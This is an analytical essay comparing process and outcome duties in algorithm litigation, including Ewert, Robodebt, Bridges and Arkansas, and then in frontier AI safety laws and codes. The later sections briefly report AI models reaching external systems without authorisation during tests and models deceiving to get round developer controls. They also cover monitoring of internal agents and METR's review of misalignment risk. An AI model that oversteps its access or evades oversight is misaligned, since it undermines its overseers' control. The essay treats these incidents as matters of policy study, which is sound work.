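Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's three recognised Indigenous peoples. The Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, had used five tests to estimate the risk he posed. Matychuk explains in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* that the results of such tests can affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and permission to leave prison under escort. Ewert argued that nobody had shown the tests worked for Indigenous people.

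The prison statute requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about a prisoner is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. The trial judge found that the service had breached this duty and Ewert's constitutional rights, and temporarily barred it from using the results on him. The Federal Court of Appeal overturned both findings. In June 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada (2018) restored the finding that the service had breached the statute, but rejected the constitutional claims because there was no proof that the tests overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners.

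The central question in the case was whether a test score counts as "information". The judges held that it does, partly because the service valued the tests for being scientifically verifiable, and so ought to make sure they were accurate. They also pointed out that a test can underestimate risk, which endangers the public. The service had long known of concerns that the tests might be culturally biased, but had neither properly investigated those concerns nor stopped using the tests on Indigenous prisoners.

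Suppose that 40% of non-Indigenous prisoners whom a test rates as high risk reoffend within five years of release, but only 25% of Indigenous prisoners with the same rating do. The rating then overstates the risk from Indigenous prisoners, and a parole board that treats the two groups alike will keep too many Indigenous people in prison. To discover this, researchers have to follow people from both groups after release. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large with 100 people in each group, but it easily could with 30. Prisoners rated most dangerous may also stay in prison longer, which makes the test's predictions about them harder to check.

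This duty resembles the duty to find out in *Bridges*, because in both cases the public body breached its duty by failing to check its tool, and the claimant did not have to prove bias. The duties differ in what the body must do after checking. A British police force that tests its software and finds bias may still decide, after serious thought, that other aims matter more. The Canadian judges said that the prison service would at least have to investigate its tests if it wanted to keep using them, and might have to stop, depending on what it found. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018) puts the burden on prison authorities to show that their tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners. Hill and Wolfe argue that, because the obligations come from the statute rather than the constitution, they extend beyond risk tests to everything the prison service does.

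But the duty only requires reasonable steps. If the service researches a test thoroughly, corrects what it can and finds nothing better, it may lawfully use that test even if it remains less accurate for some prisoners. The court also granted only a declaration, which set no deadline and let the service choose whether to validate the five tests, replace them or stop using them for Indigenous prisoners. The ruling is good evidence of what the law required, but not of whether the service later validated or replaced any of the tests.

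### Harm before remedy

The Robodebt litigation achieved far more than any of the European cases. Centrelink stopped averaging, withdrew the debts and refunded the money, and it could not have cured the breach by writing a better assessment. But this came after hundreds of thousands of people had received false bills and some had died, and a refund in 2020 was too late to help someone who had gone without food in 2017.

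One reply is that an outcome duty can be enforced before harm reaches that scale, because the first false bill was already a breach. The tribunal's early decisions could have ended the scheme if the government had been required to follow or appeal them. That would have spared many of the people billed in 2018 and 2019, though not the first few. Such a requirement is a better answer than deterrence, which failed badly here. The government promised savings within five years, and taxpayers funded the largest compensation payment 11 years later, under a new government that blamed its predecessor.

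A duty about results also needs a standard that someone can prove was met or missed. Payslips showed what Amato had earned, but no document shows whether a particular prisoner would have reoffended. If a test gives a prisoner a 30% chance of reoffending and he never does, the test was not necessarily wrong. Judges can assess its accuracy only across a group, and the prison service has the records needed. Under a pure outcome duty, Ewert would have had to prove an error with data he did not have, and his constitutional claim failed for much the same reason. He won under the statutory duty by showing that the service had not done the research. Even so, his legal battle lasted 18 years, and a prisoner cannot recover time spent at the wrong security level as Amato recovered her tax refund.

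## Why some rulings change systems and others change documents

For seven disputes that led to lawsuits, this table shows what had changed at each of the five levels by late 2026, whether or not the lawsuit caused the change.

| Dispute | Duty at issue | How it ended | Documents | Rules | Settings or model | Use | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales Police cameras | Consider; have clear rules | Declaration | Longer assessments | National guidance | Newer software from the maker | Paused, then grew | Tested; few false matches |
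| London police cameras | Have clear rules | First claim settled; second failed | New policy | Limits on places and watchlists | Threshold raised | Continues, with fixed cameras | Fewer wrong alerts |
| British visa streaming tool | Don't discriminate | Withdrawn before a hearing | New assessments | Nationality mostly removed, then restored | Narrower profiles | Spread to more visa types | No comparable figures |
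| Dutch SyRI system | Be open to checking | Legislation set aside | None known | Legal basis gone | Never published | Ended | Never measured |
| French benefit score | Be open to checking; don't discriminate | No ruling yet | Code published | None known | New model | Continues | Same groups over-represented |
| Australian Robodebt | Claim only what people owe | Declaration by consent, then settlements | None needed | Averaging alone no longer proves a debt | Averaging abandoned | Ended | Debts withdrawn, money refunded |
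| Canadian prison risk tests | Take reasonable steps towards accuracy | Declaration | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The Robodebt system changed the most, and its case was the only one in which people got back what the system had taken from them. These differences might come from the court's order, who sets the standard, whether outsiders can see a measurement, or the cost of fixing the fault.

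### The court's order

The type of order does not by itself explain whether a ruling changes a system. The South Wales and Robodebt cases both ended in a declaration, but South Wales Police went back to scanning crowds, while Centrelink gave up averaging before the court made its declaration. The police could make their scanning lawful by testing the software and writing better rules. Centrelink could not have made averaging lawful with better documents, because an averaged tax figure does not prove a debt.

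A stronger order can stop a system at once, as the SyRI ruling did. But an agency that writes its own rules, as in Arkansas, can recover much faster than one that needs new legislation.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services provides home care to disabled people through Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Nurses used to assess how many hours of care each person needed, but in 2016 the department began using an algorithm instead. According to Justia's summary of an early ruling in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the people who sued said the change had cut their hours by 43% on average and left them without enough care.

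The plaintiffs won on procedure. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had not given the public adequate notice of the rules, and barred it from using the algorithm until it had adopted them properly. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018), the department proposed an emergency rule, and a committee of state legislators approved it the same week. The emergency rule used the same algorithm.

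Griffen blocked the emergency rule the following Monday because recipients would probably have lost hours before they could comment on it, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. He also held the department in contempt of court. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in April 2019 and, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), held that the department had adopted the emergency rule properly. By then, the department had made another rule and Griffen had lifted his injunction, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

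As the Arkansas case shows, an agency that breaches a process duty can lose its system if the law makes the system depend on the process. The people who sued benefited from a delay of some months. But the orders were based on the lack of proper public notice, not on whether the hours of care were enough, so the department could try again.

Money explains even less. *Judicial Review Litigation as an Incentive to Change* (Platt, Sunkin and Calvo, 2009) points out that claimants in England rarely get compensation merely because a public body acted unlawfully. Where the law does allow it, the sums can be small. One prisoner received £300 for a six-month delay in a parole hearing. The Robodebt settlements were enormous, but they did not end the scheme, because the government had already stopped averaging. They repaired some of the harm and may deter future schemes.

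Withdrawal by agreement can be the quickest way to change a system, but it leaves the public body with the most freedom afterwards. No judgment constrained the Home Office when it started sorting visa applicants by nationality again.

### When a claimant wins but gets no remedy

English law makes it harder for a ruling on a process breach to change a system. Section 31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which Parliament added in 2015, requires the High Court to refuse a remedy if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the claimant "would not have been substantially different" without the unlawful conduct. The court may make an exception only for reasons of exceptional public interest. According to the official notes to the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*, the same test applies when a claimant seeks permission to bring the case, so a claim can fail on this ground before a full hearing.

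The imaginary benefit agency wrongly flags 8% of honest claimants in one group and 2% in another. It never assessed how its score affected the two groups, and one of the people it flagged sues. The agency admits the breach but says it would have used the same score after a proper assessment, so the judge has to predict what it would have done. If the judge thinks it highly likely that the agency would have kept the score, the claimant gets no remedy. If an assessment might well have persuaded the agency to remove postcodes from the model, the claimant can get one.

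This test makes process duties much harder to enforce than outcome duties. If an agency unlawfully stops an honest person's payments, the outcome would plainly have been different without the unlawful conduct, because that person would have been paid. By contrast, a strict judge could have refused Edward Bridges any remedy, since South Wales Police would probably have parked its van on Queen Street whatever the result of its assessment. The Court of Appeal still granted him a declaration.

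Judges also seem to have had fairly wide discretion in applying the test. Jackson's *The "highly likely" test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act* describes a 2025 immigration case, *Hippolyte*, as the first in which an appeal court reversed a refusal of relief under this provision.

Section 31(2A) rests partly on the belief that a public body that loses will usually make the same decision again, with better paperwork. Bondy, Platt and Sunkin (2015) tested this in *The Value and Effects of Judicial Review*. They collected 502 judicial review judgments from July 2010 to February 2012 and sent questionnaires to the claimants' solicitors, who replied about 198 of them. In 43 cases a court had invalidated a public body's decision, and in 34 of those the body had since decided again. It decided in the claimant's favour in 30 and made the same decision in four. Even if the other nine all went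 against the claimants, 70% of the 43 would still have ended in the claimant's favour. Earlier research put the comparable figure at about 60% in Australia, and found major changes in the challenger's favour in 40% of American cases.

These figures are good evidence against the assumption behind section 31(2A), but weaker evidence about algorithms. Most of the decisions concerned one person's care plan, licence or release from prison, and giving one person a better care plan is far cheaper than rebuilding a system that handles thousands. The study also relied on accounts from the winning side's lawyers. In two of the four cases where nothing changed, the public body had gone back and complied with the equality duties. The second minister in the Independent Living Fund case, which falls outside the study, did the same. Three cases are very few, but the pattern is unsurprising, because a duty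 to consider something leaves a public body free to reach the same decision.

### Who sets the pass mark

In these cases, public bodies had less room to carry on as before when somebody else had defined what counted as failure. Centrelink could not choose its own standard, because the Social Security Act defined a debt and a payslip could show that there was none. The Home Office faced an equally strict ban on discrimination, but a minister could make the different treatment lawful by signing an authorisation. The police chiefs who restored the more biased threshold in October 2024 faced no limit on error rates.

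Amsterdam is an exception, because it set a standard for its own fraud model and ended the project when the model failed to meet it. The law would not have stopped the city from lowering the standard, as the police chiefs did.

The National Environmental Policy Act has imposed a large process duty on U.S. federal agencies since 1970. They must write an environmental impact statement before they approve certain major projects, but the Act sets no environmental standard that the projects must meet. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a proposed ski resort on an unspoiled mountain in Washington State. The Forest Service's study ran to almost 150 pages and 12 appendices, and compared five sizes of resort, the largest with room for 10,500 skiers. It predicted that smoke from wood stoves and fireplaces in the valley would pollute the air, and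 listed steps that might reduce the pollution but did not commit anyone to taking them.

A lower court held that the Forest Service had to act to reduce the harm and needed a full plan for doing so. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the agency had to discuss ways of limiting the damage but did not have to adopt any.

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, after holding six public meetings and writing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeal court cancelled the approval because the statement did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that judges should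 defer to agencies on how much detail to include. It also held that a flawed statement does not necessarily undo an approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused the project if the statement had been better.

The American approach resembles section 31(2A) but favours the government more. An English judge who is unsure whether a proper process would have changed the result can still grant a remedy, because the section applies only when the same result is highly likely. An American judge with no particular reason to expect a different result should probably leave the approval in place.

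Environmental groups have lost all 18 cases that the Supreme Court has decided under this Act, according to the Texas Law Review's *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*. Their opponents brought the appeal in every case, which usually means that the groups had won in the court below. Those earlier wins could delay projects. Schiff and Yates, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complain that some lower courts turned a purely procedural duty into a powerful weapon against infrastructure. Construction of the railway, for example, had still not begun more than three years after the board approved it. A process duty with a strong remedy can therefore stop projects. But a court that cancels approvals for gaps in the paperwork will stop good projects as well as harmful ones, and delay is not evidence that agencies design better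 projects.

The difference between the two kinds of duty can also shrink over time. The American Civil Rights Act bans discrimination at work, which sounds like an outcome duty. The sociologist Lauren Edelman notes in *Working Law* (2016) that virtually all companies now have anti-discrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain under-represented in the workplace as a whole. She calls the result "symbolic civil rights". Dobbin, reviewing the book, explains how this can happen. The Act is written in very general terms, so judges work out what compliance means by reacting to the defences employers offer, such as a procedure for harassment complaints. If judges see the same procedure in case after case, they may come to treat having one as compliance.

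Under-representation has causes other than discrimination by employers, so it does not prove that the policies fail. But the mechanism is a danger for algorithms, whose effects are even harder for a judge to see than an office manager's behaviour. The official who called the Home Office's new visa process "legally bulletproof" was describing its defences against lawsuits. The British rule against ticking boxes gives claimants some protection, but only if judges are willing to examine the quality of a test, not just whether there was one.

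### Who can see the measurement

Deanna Amato had the crucial measurement in her own pay records. Most people an algorithm has flagged have no such evidence, because they do not know how often it is wrong or about whom. The best thing a process duty can do for them is make the public body find out and tell others.

*Bridges* probably helped make evidence of racial bias public by encouraging the National Physical Laboratory's trial with volunteers. A police force that now chose one of the thresholds at which the trial found bias would be ignoring a public warning. By contrast, the public knew nothing about the bias in the national database when the police chiefs restored the old threshold.

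A measurement alone does not force anybody to act. The Department for Work and Pensions found disparities in its model for benefit advances but kept using it. Cnaf, the French benefits agency, studied who got high scores and then introduced a new model that over-represents the same groups. Outsiders can do more with a figure when there is a limit to compare it with, and they need the figure to enforce the limit. In Robodebt they had both, which may be why a legal aid office could bring down a national scheme with one person's payslips. The streaming tool is an exception because it used nationality openly, so JCWI did not need error rates to challenge it.

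### What the fix costs

Public bodies often make the easy changes, such as Essex Police's filter for poor-quality watchlist photographs, and avoid the disruptive ones. Police chiefs abandoned the higher database threshold when forces complained that they were losing leads. The Home Office withdrew its streaming tool when the pandemic had left it with few applications to sort.

Two English and Welsh cases about young people show how cost can shape the response to a ruling. Platt and colleagues studied both in research that included 42 interviews, mostly with council officials. In 2003 the High Court held that the London borough of Hillingdon had to keep supporting young people who had arrived as unaccompanied asylum-seeking children until they were 21, or longer if they stayed in full-time education. Councils depended largely on central government for the money and thought it was far too little.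 The duty was to provide actual services, but many councils complied on paper by listing the young people under the correct section of the law without giving them much more help.

In the second case, in 2005, a judge strongly criticised Caerphilly council in Wales for failing a boy who had left a young offender institution. The council said he would not cooperate, but the judge replied that this did not release it from its duties, and set out in detail what councils must do. Officials were shocked and thought the judgment harsh, but an interviewee later described its effect as "massive", and care plans became more thorough. The change mainly required staff to work differently, rather than a large new budget. This account comes from people in the council describing their own improvement, so it may be too favourable.

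The cost of a remedy probably matters most when the law lets a public body choose among remedies. The Australian government gave up Robodebt's projected savings and promised refunds because no cheaper fix would have been lawful.

### How far the rulings caused the changes

Seven disputes are too few to separate four explanations, especially since Robodebt had both an external standard and a visible measurement. The seven are also unusual. Campaign groups or their staff helped to bring five of them, but interest groups and charities brought only 14 of the 502 judged claims that Bondy and colleagues collected. Campaigners look for systems that affect many people and for claims they might win, so these cases probably involve systems that are unusually open to challenge.

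Court judgments are also unrepresentative of legal disputes. In the study, housing and homelessness cases made up about a quarter of the judicial review claims filed but only 2% of those that reached a final judgment, largely because councils settle them. Public bodies have good reason to settle claims they expect to lose, so anyone who counts only rulings will miss some of the clearest changes, such as the end of the streaming tool.

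Change can follow even when the claimant loses. Bondy and colleagues found that 79% of the claimants who won gained something tangible, such as a service or a fresh decision, but so did 40% of those who lost. One council that had successfully defended cuts to its care budget dropped some of them anyway, rewrote its template for equality assessments and trained its staff. Some of the losing claimants might have got what they wanted without suing, so the 40% does not measure what lawsuits achieve.

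Suppliers, journalists and regulators also change systems. NEC's software update and France's prefilled benefit forms would have altered two of these systems without any lawsuit. The Metropolitan Police faced a lawsuit and had a laboratory report when it raised its threshold, and nobody outside the force can say which influenced the decision more.

Platt and colleagues compared the number of judicial review claims against 149 English councils from 2002 to 2005 with the government's ratings of the councils, from zero to four stars. The average council faced five claims a year, and one faced 103. Councils with more claims had lower ratings, after allowing for differences such as deprivation and population. But among councils with the same number of claims in a year, those whose number had risen had slightly higher ratings. The researchers took this as a sign that the shock of extra litigation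 pushes councils to improve, though they warned that something else could be causing both the rise in claims and the higher ratings.

The study is decent evidence that bad councils attract lawsuits, but much weaker evidence that lawsuits make them better. Suppose two councils each face ten claims this year, and one faced five last year while the other faced ten. The model predicts a higher rating for the first council. That council may have learned from the surge in lawsuits, but the result fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that the second council has been badly run for longer. In the model, each extra claim lowers a council's predicted score by 0.051, and each claim by which the number has risen since last year adds back 0.032. A council whose claims rise by one is therefore still predicted to do slightly worse that year than if they had stayed the same. The ratings also covered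 whole councils, so they could not show whether the service people had sued over had improved.

A better test for algorithms would track things that officials, not suppliers, control, such as the match threshold or the length of a watchlist, and compare public bodies that had lost a case with similar ones that had not. Too few of them currently publish these figures for anyone to run this test.

### What process duties are good for

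Process duties are still useful because they apply before anyone has suffered harm and a claimant can enforce them without data. Jeffrey Ewert did so in Canada with a duty to take reasonable steps.

Process duties can also reveal facts that opponents then use. The Forest Service's ski resort study predicted that 31 of the 75 wildlife species it examined would decline within ten years. The agency could still have approved the resort, but objectors could quote its figures. Claimants in France are now using Cnaf's own study in the same way.

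There is also a reasonable argument for leaving the standard open. Legislators may not know enough to choose a good one, and a badly chosen limit, such as one on the ratio between groups' error rates, could make things worse. A few years of compulsory testing would give them a better basis for choosing.

This defence works only if the body publishes what it finds and readers can invoke a stricter duty. American environmental law often meets both conditions, because impact statements are public and Congress followed the 1970 Act with laws on clean air, clean water and endangered species that do limit what agencies may do. British visa sorting meets neither, because the risk profiles are secret and a minister can authorise much of the discrimination that an applicant would want to challenge.

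## What frontier AI safety laws and codes require

American states have so far regulated the most capable AI models mainly through process duties. California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out which dangers they test for and what they do about them. European law also requires developers to reduce serious risks, while the US federal government relies on voluntary promises.

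The California and New York laws cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | The developer | Process |
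| New York, RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The developer | Process |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit | The developer | Process |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, keep models secure | The developer first, then the European Commission | Reasonable steps |
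| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor, board oversight | The developer | No legal duty |

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a consensus on this approach is emerging, and a Michigan bill is another example of it.

### The duty of care that California's governor vetoed

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. It required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. This was a reasonable-steps duty, because a developer with an excellent written protocol could still have broken the law by leaving out an available safeguard. The bill also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and required yearly outside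 audits and a way to shut a model down. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but legislators softened this to reasonable care after industry objections.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the Kiowa County Press, he wrote that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, and that small models could be just as dangerous. Other critics said that nobody could know what reasonable care meant for a model that did not yet exist, and that a developer who gives a model away cannot control what others do with it.

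Newsom mainly objected to which models the bill covered. A bill aimed at dangerous models of any size could have addressed this objection and kept the duty of care. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still selects models by the computing power used to train them but contains no duty of care. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Between the two bills, a working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. According to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, the report treats third-party risk evaluations as essential. SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification, because it requires developers only to describe their approach to outside assessment.

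### California: follow the framework you wrote

The main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics. These include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer then applies, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law leaves the content to the developer, who chooses the thresholds, decides which safeguards are adequate and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold.

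When a developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with their frameworks, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a breach. The ban on misleading statements is an outcome duty of a sort, but the outcome it requires is an accurate document.

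The strictest duty is to comply with one's own framework, though how strict it is depends on what the developer wrote. Suppose a company promises not to release a model without extra safeguards if, in tests, the model enables novices to complete more than 30% of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. If a new model enables them to complete 34%, releasing it without the safeguards would be a breach, even if the company had thought carefully about the decision. If the company had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards", it could consider them and then release the model without them.

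The company could also raise the limit to 40%. The law allows this if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The wording seems to let the company release the model the day after the change and explain it four weeks later, though the summary published with the model would have to cover the assessment. A framework must also explain how the company updates it, so a company could commit to a notice period, but it could amend that commitment too. The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy has the same weakness, since the force can rewrite the limits its officers must obey.

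The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so people like Edward Bridges or Deanna Amato could not sue a company under this law.

Brookings, another think tank, describes the law as requiring disclosure rather than limiting what models can do. This is fair, but the disclosure has some legal force, because the Attorney General can hold a company to whatever it has published until the company changes it.

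### New York: the release ban that did not survive

New York's RAISE Act came close to imposing an outcome duty. The version the governor first signed, in December 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) adds that developers had to put safeguards in place against such a risk. The ban would have worked like the reasonable-steps duty in SB 1047, because the test was whether the remaining risk was reasonable, but a court, not the developer, would have made the final decision on whether it was.

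The ban never took effect. The governor negotiated a replacement with legislators and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the new version removed the ban and a requirement for yearly independent audits. The bill text from the New York State Senate repeals the original article and replaces it with a framework duty that follows California's almost word for word.

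Under the one ban on operating a model that remains in that text, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement listing the developer's name, addresses, main owners and three contacts. Breaches of other duties carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private individuals cannot sue under the Act.

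New York is stricter on reporting. Developers must report a critical safety incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, whereas California's default is 15 days, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. But the duty covers fewer events than one might expect:

- The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts only if someone dies or gets hurt.
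- Loss of control over a model also counts only if it causes death or injury.
- Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.
- Harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

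The theft of an entire model therefore would not by itself require the developer to report it. In 2026 several companies disclosed that models had reached external systems during tests. Most of these incidents probably fell below the New York threshold too, since nobody was hurt.

A reporting duty is a process duty even though harm triggers it. A developer whose model contributed to a disaster would comply with this part of the law by reporting it within three days. Officials can still learn from the reports about failures at several companies, but the public will learn less. The Act exempts the reports from New York's freedom of information law, and the office will publish only anonymised and combined information, starting in 2028. In Britain, a freedom of information request revealed the bias in the benefits department's model.

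### Audits in Illinois and drafts in Congress

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, requires annual independent audits of whether companies comply with their own standards. New York dropped a similar audit requirement. Most of the technology industry lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

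An audit of this kind makes false claims of compliance harder to sustain, but it doesn't test whether the company's standard is adequate. If a company's framework says that it reviews 10% of what its AI agents do inside the company, the auditor can check whether it does, but need not ask whether 10% is enough to catch a dangerous agent. If the company cuts the figure to 2% and publishes its reasons, the next audit will check for 2%.

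Congress may yet override all three state laws. President Trump's 2025 executive order against state AI laws does not displace them by itself, because that would take further action by agencies or courts, according to JD Supra. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, but House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

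A Senate draft reported in September went further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That would bring back something like SB 1047 at the national level. Neither draft appears to have become law, so the state duties remain in force.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable in Europe

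Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duty to mitigate gives the Act more substance than SB 53, because a developer that found a serious danger, recorded it accurately and released the model unchanged would struggle to show that it had complied.

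The EU AI Act does not say how far a developer must reduce a risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, addresses this in its safety and security chapter. A company that signs the chapter defines in advance which risks it will accept, using measurable capability levels and a safety margin, and may not go ahead with a model whose risks do not meet those criteria. The company therefore sets its own limit in Europe too, but must justify it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

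The Commission can also disagree with a developer's judgment. The Act lets it demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began in August 2026, a year after the duties did. As with the British employer's duty to make reasonable adjustments, the company first judges what is reasonable and someone else can overrule it. The effect of these powers will depend on whether the Commission tests models itself or mostly reads what the companies send.

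The code also requires outside testing except in limited cases, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company has looked for qualified outside evaluators and found none. This is stricter than the technology trade association CCIA implied when, arguing against compulsory audits in New York, it said that companies following the code may choose internal assessments instead of external ones. Article 55 still binds Meta, which declined to sign the code.

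### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a two-page safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers that companies should have under the accord: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding.

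One sentence in the accord reads like an outcome duty, because it states that companies should ensure that their models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. If the accord were law, a single such incident would be a breach, however good the company's controls were. Mascellino connects this sentence to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, including four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment.

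The commitments with dates are all about process. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

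A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls that "monitor the alignment of models" to prevent unexpected access. A company could have such monitoring in place and still have incidents.

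Nobody has said what qualifies an auditor either. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells this kind of assessment, asks who will audit the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She has a commercial interest in accreditation rules, but the question is a good one because the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor.

The government has a separate voluntary process for reviewing frontier models, which began with an executive order on 2 June. In September, campaigners wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework for these reviews (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While such a framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a review could lead officials to object to a model.

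### How companies have rewritten their frameworks

Companies had safety frameworks before any law required them, and they have published their reasons for loosening them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it would handle that risk through its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

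Anthropic weakened a more basic promise in February 2026. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, had committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. Along with weakening that commitment, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. It also said that tests had not clearly shown whether a model had crossed a threshold.

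These reasons are serious, because a company that pauses alone may well achieve little and the uncertainty about thresholds is real. But both companies were responding to competition, which will be strongest when a safeguard is expensive and a rival is about to release something better, and that is when the public most needs companies to follow their frameworks. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic changed its framework, but it required the company only to publish the new version with a justification.

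The new policy also added regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to check than the old policy did, so it is not merely a retreat.

A company can also weaken its framework by interpreting it narrowly. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods, and admitted that its wording was ambiguous. Judges decided what the police policy meant in the London facial recognition case, but under SB 53 only the Attorney General could ask a court to decide what OpenAI's framework meant.

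### What METR found when it checked

Anthropic claimed in its risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The evaluation group METR examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026.

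METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability is a poor long-term reason for reassurance, since Anthropic and its competitors are working to make their models more capable.

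METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, even if nothing in the published report was false. American state laws allow redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so other companies' documents may also look better in their public versions than in full.

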